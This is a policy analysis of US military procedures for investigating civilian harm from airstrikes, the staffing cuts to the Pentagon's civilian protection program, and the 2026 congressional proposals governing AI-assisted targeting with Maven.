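The combatant command that carried out a strike normally begins the inquiry into it. A prosecutor would need to know who saw the warnings before the strike, and most of that evidence is in military files. What the public learns therefore depends on how thoroughly the command examines its own work and how much the Pentagon releases.

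### From a first report to a criminal inquiry

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) directs each combatant commander to set up a civilian harm assessment cell, whose staff collect reports of harm from military units, intelligence agencies, aid groups, the press and the public. A case can go through four steps, though many end after the first or second.

| Step | Main question | Who orders or approves it | Independence from the command |
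|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Did US forces operate near that place at that time? | The commander or a designee | The command's own cell may do it; any other unit must not have taken part in the strike |
| Civilian harm assessment | Did US forces more likely than not harm civilians? | The commander or a designee | The same as for the initial review |
| Command investigation | What happened, why, and did anyone break the rules? | A commander, who appoints the investigating officer | The instruction does not require an outsider |
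| Criminal inquiry | Did someone commit a crime? | A military criminal investigative agency, usually after a referral | The agency is separate from the command |

Suppose the bomb meant for the port warehouse has hit the clinic, and a nurse posts a video of the ruins. The cell needs the date, the time and the exact location. Its staff look for duplicate reports and search the operational records for a US strike that matches. If they find none, they can recommend closing the case. A wrong time in the video's caption could end the inquiry, so the instruction tells staff to search an area and period wide enough to allow for such errors.

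Assessors then apply the "more likely than not" test, which is met if there is reason to believe US forces caused the civilian harm and no stronger reason to believe they did not. They do not have to examine images to reach this finding. The low threshold is sensible because the finding does not mean that anyone broke the law. Assessors should explain how the harm probably came about, but they are not required to interview the officers who approved the strike. A commander may also order one assessment for a series of operations, which would make it harder to trace the deaths in the clinic to one old database record.

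A commander can order a command investigation if questions remain or if someone may have broken the rules. The appointment order sets the questions, and the investigating officer takes statements, reviews documents and recommends changes or discipline. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* points out that the rule against using people involved in the strike applies to assessments but not to these investigations. Central Command did appoint a general from outside the command for the Minab inquiry, but it also received the findings.

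If staff find credible evidence of a crime during an assessment, they must stop, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators, such as the Army's Criminal Investigation Division. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to charge service members with murder or manslaughter. Commanders generally still make that decision for dereliction of duty, the most likely charge after a mistaken strike.

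When several commands take part in an operation, the supported commander oversees the assessment. In the war with Iran, that commander is Admiral Cooper, whose own headquarters approved the targets. His staff can ask the DIA for the history of a record or the CDAO for a software log, but neither reports to him.

### How well have past inquiries worked?

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, found that the military was inconsistent about when and how it investigated. The researchers spent two years on 228 investigations, according to Just Security. Investigators had inspected the site in only 16 percent of the cases (about 36), The Intercept (2020) reported.

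The study found that investigators rarely sought out witnesses. Some sites were surely too dangerous to visit, but investigators could have called survivors by phone or video. They relied mainly on the military's own records, which were often flawed or out of date. For example, an investigator who checks the ruined clinic against the 2012 warehouse file will conclude that the bomb hit a naval building.

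Two of the study's researchers add in Just Security that investigating officers usually came from other duties and often lacked training in skills such as interviewing. A retired service member told the researchers that the atmosphere in a command shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry."

The New York Times studied the earlier step, the assessments. Through information requests and lawsuits, it obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Azmat Khan's December 2021 article on them, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, gives these figures:

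- The military judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.
- Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases, which is at most 25.
- They interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases.
- One record mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement, and none contained a finding of wrongdoing or any discipline.

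The command that approved a strike often assessed it too. Assessors regularly dismissed reports of civilian deaths because video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too short to be conclusive. After a 2016 strike near the Syrian village of Tokhar, US forces reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers.

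Captain Bill Urban, then Central Command's spokesman, replied that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline. He was right about the law. Assessments are also not meant to assign blame, and the newspaper had fewer than half of them. But assessors who spoke to witnesses in only two cases were unlikely to find much negligence, so the lack of findings is weak evidence that nobody was negligent.

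The military also missed chances to learn from these cases. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, tried to analyze the assessments together for a 2018 Pentagon study. He said almost all of his findings were cut from it.

### The program that was meant to fix this

The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm was partly a response to such criticism. It contained 133 actions, including creating assessment cells in the commands, a shared database of incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and collect lessons.

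The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found in May that the department had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by September 2025. Some of the problems began under the Biden administration, when hiring was slow and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Testers also found the database unusable, although the Army still expected to have a first version ready by October 2025.

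In February 2025, the Army's leadership and the Pentagon's policy office separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. The Army then stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and staff left or moved to other jobs. The table lists figures from officials, internal documents and news reports.

| Office | Staff before the cuts | Staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
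| Whole program | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 or 16 | 1 |

The smaller figure for Central Command comes from Cooper, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The larger one comes from Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation that draws on internal memos. The command had said it needed at least nine people. In April 2025, it told The Intercept (2025) that its team would continue.

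Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the program "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality." The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. The claim of redundancy has some merit because commands already had lawyers, targeting specialists and collateral damage analysts, but they also had them during the strikes that Khan investigated.

The commanders disagreed with Hegseth. Early in 2025 he offered them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the program. Nine chose the first, which preserved the most of the program, and the other two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Saving money is a weak explanation for the decision, since the program cost about $80 million a year, about 4 percent of what the Pentagon wants to spend on command-and-control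 licenses and engineering in fiscal 2027.

As of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the February 2025 proposals, according to the inspector general. Offices had cut the program anyway, which makes it harder to identify who decided to accept the extra risk.

The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying because it had appointed a responsible official and still had full-time staff at the center. He saw no need for a compliance plan and said the center and the policy should reflect the current leaders' priorities. The inspector general answered that the law also requires specific work, such as investigating allegations and sharing lessons.

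In April 2026, Colby proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, partly to handle investigations and reports to Congress. The center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, and every regional command could have a team again. The proposal had not taken effect when ProPublica described it in August.

Oversight from outside the commands has also weakened. Allam reports that the administration fired inspectors general. The Pentagon's, Robert Storch, was among those President Trump removed in January 2025. Storch's former office still published its critical report on the program, so it has kept some independence. But it can only recommend changes, and the Pentagon had not accepted the main ones when the report came out.

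### Can AI replace some of the missing staff?

The remaining staff at the center have developed an AI assistant that analyzes data on civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent. The center has also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of where civilians are. A defense official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection."

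Both tools seem designed mainly for planning, before or during operations. They could help an analyst notice the clinic, but an investigator would still have to find out why nobody did. The published account of the exercise gives no error rate for the assistant. Without the abandoned database, staff also have no standard collection of past incidents they can use to check what the tools miss.

Because of the staff shortage, Southern Command had no way to receive evidence of civilian casualties when Airwars tried to send it some after the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the center, but two defense officials said its nine remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

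### What does the count of 153 leave out?

An unpublished Pentagon review that reached Congress in August 2026 found that US forces killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all of them in Yemen (Finley, 2026, *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*). The review attributes the deaths to three strikes in April 2025. The deadliest, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people.

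The Pentagon based these findings on intelligence, images and public reporting. It decided not to make condolence payments for any of the three strikes and did not explain why. The law does not require such payments, but the Pentagon had promised them after the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021.

Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, describes several gaps in the count:

- **Unfinished cases.** The Pentagon was still reviewing another 15 attacks.
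- **Boat strikes.** The review found no civilian deaths in the campaign against alleged drug boats, which killed more than 120 people in 2025. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists." If it treats everyone aboard as a legitimate target, the count will be zero whoever they were.
- **Other deaths in Yemen.** The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group, counted at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured in the same campaign.

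The official figure is about 64 percent of the Yemen Data Project's minimum. Some of the difference may disappear when the Pentagon finishes its reviews. The rest could come from deaths for which the military found too little evidence, or from people whom the military and the Project classify differently.

The count for 2025 also excludes everyone killed in the 2026 war with Iran. In May, Cooper said he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties, though US forces had used 13,629 munitions. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in which civilians were reportedly harmed. If Central Command assesses few of them, next year's official count will be low regardless of how many people died.

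### What records should an AI-assisted strike leave?

An investigator who wants to know why Maven displayed the clinic as a warehouse needs more than the approved target list. The table lists six kinds of record that would help.

| Record | What it could show about the port strike |
|---|---|
| Data used | Whether the outline came from the 2012 file, and whether Maven held a newer image |
| Model and software version | Which model wrote the summary, and whether an update had recently changed it |
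| Recommendation | The exact label, ranking and warnings on the officer's screen |
| Edits | Who moved an outline, rewrote a summary or dismissed an alert |
| Approver | Which officer approved the strike, and under what delegated authority |
| Times | When each step happened, and whether anyone opened a recent image before the approval |

The system should save each recommendation immediately, because nobody can reliably recreate it later. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the Pentagon may have replaced the model by then. For example, an investigator would now have trouble testing how Claude summarized a particular file in February, because the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools.

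The text would take up little storage space. At about four characters per token, the 20 billion tokens that the Pentagon reported for one day come to roughly 80 gigabytes. Thirty-eight such days would produce about 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Video and satellite images take far more space, but the log could link to the stored files instead of copying them.

A complete log can show that an officer had an image open for nine seconds, but not whether the officer looked at the gate. Once officers know that investigators will read the log, some may open every image just to leave a record. Investigators would still need statements from the people involved.

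Record-keeping has been an issue since early in Project Maven, when Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former head of the NGA, challenged the project's founder about it. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly what Maven logs about a strike, how long it keeps the logs or who can read them. Palantir's documentation for Foundry, its commercial data platform, describes audit logs of users' actions. Maven probably has something similar, but those logs may not connect a dismissed warning to a particular strike.

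The instruction on civilian harm requires commands to keep their reviews, assessments and investigations. It lists sources of information and any lessons among the contents of an assessment report, but does not specifically mention AI tools. A commander could fill this gap by using the appointment order to require the investigating officer to obtain the six records. The officer would probably need help from CDAO or Palantir to get them, and both have a stake in what the records show.

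### What Congress asked about AI in Iran

In early March, NOTUS asked leaders of the House Armed Services Committee what they knew about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and that he would push for classified briefings. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved a strike, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

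Rogers's lack of interest matters because the chairman largely controls the committee's hearings and subpoenas. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a person always makes the decision to use a weapon. Rogers could not confirm this, so Wittman may have been relying on the Pentagon's general assurances. The Pentagon did not answer NOTUS's questions about AI in the strikes.

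Later testimony added little about individual strikes. Cooper said that humans make the final decisions, and Stanley gave the total number of targets Maven had helped US forces hit. Senator Mark Kelly asked Cooper about the cut from ten civilian-harm staff to one, according to Kelly's office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). Eleven senators wrote to Hegseth in April about the cuts and the deaths in Iran. When ProPublica asked about the letter, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department would "respond directly" to Congress, so the public may never see the reply.

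Members may have learned more in classified briefings, but a general briefing on how Maven works would reveal little about how officers use it under pressure. A committee could instead request the six records for a random sample of 50 strikes and have cleared staff check how old the intelligence was, what warnings appeared and how long each approval took. If the Pentagon could not produce the records, the committee would at least know that investigators don't have them either.

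## What rules has Congress proposed, and which gaps would they close?

Members of Congress proposed several rules for military AI in 2026, but none had become law by 8 December. The most important are in the annual defense authorization bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The Senate version would write into law much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, while the House version would extend the directive to software such as Maven. A separate House bill would require officers to check AI-assisted targets against a second source.

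To compare these proposals, suppose the 2012 record in the port example still treats the naval warehouse and the clinic as one site. Maven retrieves the record from the database and ranks the site near the top of a list of suggested targets, and an officer approves the strike after one minute.

### Where the defense bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44–12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own 18–9 about a week later, MeriTalk reported. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill got 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), short of the 60 it needed.

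On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, based on the House's bill and the committee's own draft. Since the negotiators worked from a committee draft, senators probably never voted on floor amendments. The House released a version the same day, but the two did not fully match, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

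In early December, it was therefore undecided whether the House provision on targeting software would become law. The wording discussed below dates from May to July, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped any of it.

### The House provision on targeting software

As drafted by a subcommittee in May, Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Secretary of Defense one year to update the department's policies, including Directive 3000.09. The update would have to cover both autonomous weapons and AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The section's examples include target development and weaponeering, so it would cover Maven. The Pentagon could no longer exclude such software from its policy on the ground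 that it doesn't fire weapons.

The new policies would sort systems into categories based on factors such as how much a person is involved and how serious the consequences are. Each category would have its own rules for approval, testing, training and human override. The policies must also make systems auditable and set procedures for quickly returning a tool to use after its software, model or data changes. Those procedures matter when a language model changes in the middle of a campaign, but the section emphasizes speed and does not give the commander a right to delay an update or see its test results.

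Congress would let the Secretary decide nearly all of the rules' content. For example, the requirements for operator intervention would only have to be "realistic and combat-effective". No current program would have to stop while the Pentagon writes the rules. However, the Secretary would have to report to Congress at least every six months through 2032 on which systems the department has approved, restricted or suspended.

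Section 1501 creates a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1512 makes Hegseth's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of public release a legal objective for the department's shared AI platforms. It also requires a registry of each system's version history and performance, which an investigator could use to find out which model wrote a summary. Under the same section, the Secretary must comply with all applicable testing requirements, including those in department policy. This might make it harder for the Barrier Removal Board to waive a test, though the board could argue that a rule it has waived is no longer "applicable".

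### The Senate's framework

The Senate committee went into more detail about the systems themselves. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee would also write the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

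The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. That is a large job for an office that has already lost more than half its staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The draft would also ban AI outright from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The monitoring ban resembles one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up. If Congress enacted it, a contract that allowed "any lawful use" would not allow such monitoring, and the military could not change that limit on its own.

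Most of this text came from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted it, along with substantial parts of Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly still voted against the defense bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran.

Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin had less success with their bills. Gillibrand wanted to ban the use of AI in choosing targets for nuclear weapons, as well as in launching them, and the committee left that out. Liang mentions no part of Slotkin's proposal that the committee adopted, and finds the committee's protection against domestic surveillance less specific than the protections in the other Democratic senators' bills. Neither senator is likely to have had another chance to amend the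 text in public after the failed vote in July.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced this short bill in July. Beyer said that no machine should have the power to kill a person "on its own", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. Maven doesn't have that power, but the bill is broader than his remark suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) applies to any use of force "involving" an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system".

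The first clause would require the Secretary to set up procedures that identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending such a use of force. This would save investigators some work, but the procedures would not identify anyone who maintained the database or released the software, so they could add to the tendency to blame the last person in the process.

The second clause requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the armed forces decide to kill deliberately with such a system. The word "or" weakens the requirement considerably, because an officer who watches the system and can stop it provides oversight without having to approve each strike. The clause would change nothing for Maven, since an officer already approves each target.

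The third clause is the most useful. For five years after the bill becomes law, it would require the commander or operator to verify any target with a second source or with data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The wording leaves room for evasion, because a mostly AI-written report that includes one sentence from an analyst might qualify.

The bill exempts US missile defenses and other systems that intercept weapons fired at the United States or its forces, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. But the exemption applies to the whole requirement, including the duty to name a responsible person, which takes no time during an attack. The exemption would cover the Patriot, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

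The Act also does not define "artificial intelligence-enabled system". Read broadly, the term would cover almost every strike that a command prepares with Maven. A Pentagon lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, because the heading of the proposed section refers to "weapons systems". Congress could settle this by adopting the definition in section 1513.

Axios considered the defense bill the most likely way for such limits to become law. The House passed that bill within days of the Act's introduction, which left little time to combine the two.

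### A command for drones and robots

Section 917 of the Senate draft would also allow a four-star command for uncrewed weapons, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the section as "permitting" the command, so the Pentagon would not have to create it. Congressional officials said Ukraine's example influenced the idea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

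Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is very similar. He wants it to have "service-like authorities" and to combine buying equipment with using it, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department still needs legislation. Until then a team called Project Agincourt, which the head of the Defense Innovation Unit leads with a senior Navy SEAL, will prepare the way. Each service will also set up a component for the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. (Southern Command has had a body of its own with the same name since April, but that one is not a combatant command.)

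The services usually buy equipment and the combatant commands fight with it, but this would change for drones. Special Operations Command already has the power to do both. The new commander would probably develop drones, train their crews and send them to a regional commander, who would still approve strikes in the region.

This could make responsibility clearer in one respect. If a drone's software failed after an update, the officer who had supplied it would be a combatant commander with legal duties, which the head of CDAO is not. But the new headquarters would operate alongside the services, CDAO and the drone program manager whom Hegseth appointed in June, and someone would have to decide which of them approves an update.

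The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) objects that section 917 would "greatly complicate" how all the services develop, buy and use uncrewed systems. The association speaks for airmen, whose service would lose some control, but its concern about overlap is fair. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* adds that the Pentagon has been considering cutting combatant commands to reduce bureaucracy. Neither Hegseth's announcement nor the Senate's summary gives the new command any role in running Maven.

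### What would the rules have done at the port?

The table applies each proposal to the strike that the officer approved in one minute.

| Proposal | What it would have required | Of whom | Effect on the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| House section 1513 | Rules for testing, auditing and overriding Maven's recommendations | The Secretary of Defense | Depends on the rules the Secretary writes |
| Senate framework | Appropriate human judgment, and a record of why the system chose the target | The approving officer; the department | Probably none beforehand, but useful evidence afterwards |
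| Human Authority Act | A named officer, human oversight and a second source | The Secretary to set procedures; the officer to check | Stops it if the second source shows the clinic |
| Gillibrand's nuclear ban | Nothing, because the bomb is conventional | Nobody | None |
| New combatant command | Nothing, unless its drones took part | Its commander | None |

The Human Authority Act comes closest to preventing the strike, but the 2012 record would satisfy its verification clause because an analyst, not AI, wrote it. The officer could find the words "naval warehouse" in the old file and truthfully report having verified the target. To close this gap, the clause would have to require a recent source independent of that record.

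None of the proposals sets a minimum time for approval, and none is aimed at the neglected record. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker on Minab. Baker blamed both the people who had failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". The bills mostly regulate that system. A rule about the database would have to require a designated DIA official to review records on a schedule, and give that official enough analysts to do it.

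The incident programs might also miss this case. Maven would have worked as designed by passing on the record it was given, so staff might not report an AI failure. Reports of near misses could be more useful. If an officer noticed the clinic and refused the target, a report in the Senate's repository could warn other commands about records of the same age.

### Should these rules be in a statute?

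A directive binds officers, but the department that issued it can rewrite it without Congress. President Trump's June memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer note that Kelly's provision would effectively override any revision that took people out of the decision to use force. The Pentagon's waiver board also could not waive a statute. Without a statute, members of Congress can do little more than ask questions. Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six in June about the new directive, including how it would prevent friendly fire, according to his office.

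Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The bills would only partly do so. The Senate draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would still leave the department a large say in what is appropriate. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee compliance. Federal law already required a policy on civilian harm when the Pentagon cut most of the staff who carried it out.

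The most common objection is that checks take time. Suppose checking a second source takes five minutes per target. The 1,000 targets of the war's first day would then take about 83 hours, or just over four hours for each of twenty officers. Staff could do most of this work before the war, because buildings don't move. A missile launcher about to fire is harder to check, but live drone video would probably count as a source that AI did not generate. The Act also requires the Pentagon to report, within a year, how far its procedures have prevented or delayed the use of force, so Congress would get some evidence about delays.

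Rules can also stay in force after the technology they were written for has changed. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight", but that it would be hard to loosen the restrictions in time as the tools improve. The Human Authority Act addresses this by letting the second-source rule expire after five years. That is crude, since the rule would lapse even if the software still made the same mistakes. It would be better to end the rule when tests show that officers using Maven reliably catch planted errors without it.

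A third objection is that Congress should not tell commanders how to fight. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and statutes largely establish the chain of command. None of these bills would let a member of Congress choose or veto a target. A duty to check a building's current use would leave the commander free to decide how to check it. Requiring a fixed number of minutes per approval would interfere more, because some targets need far more attention than others.

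### What the November elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The outgoing Congress can still pass the defense bill before then. Any bill it leaves unfinished lapses in early January, so the sponsors of the Human Authority Act would have to reintroduce it.

The elections should matter most for the committees. Jack Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House armed services committees, would normally become their chairmen. Reed's bill supplied most of the Senate framework, and Smith wanted much more information about AI in the strikes on Iran. They could attach conditions to Maven's funding, such as keeping a log of every recommendation. Trump could veto a bill with such conditions, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to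 override him. The committees can issue subpoenas without the President's signature, so the new majority may learn more about past strikes before it can change the rules.
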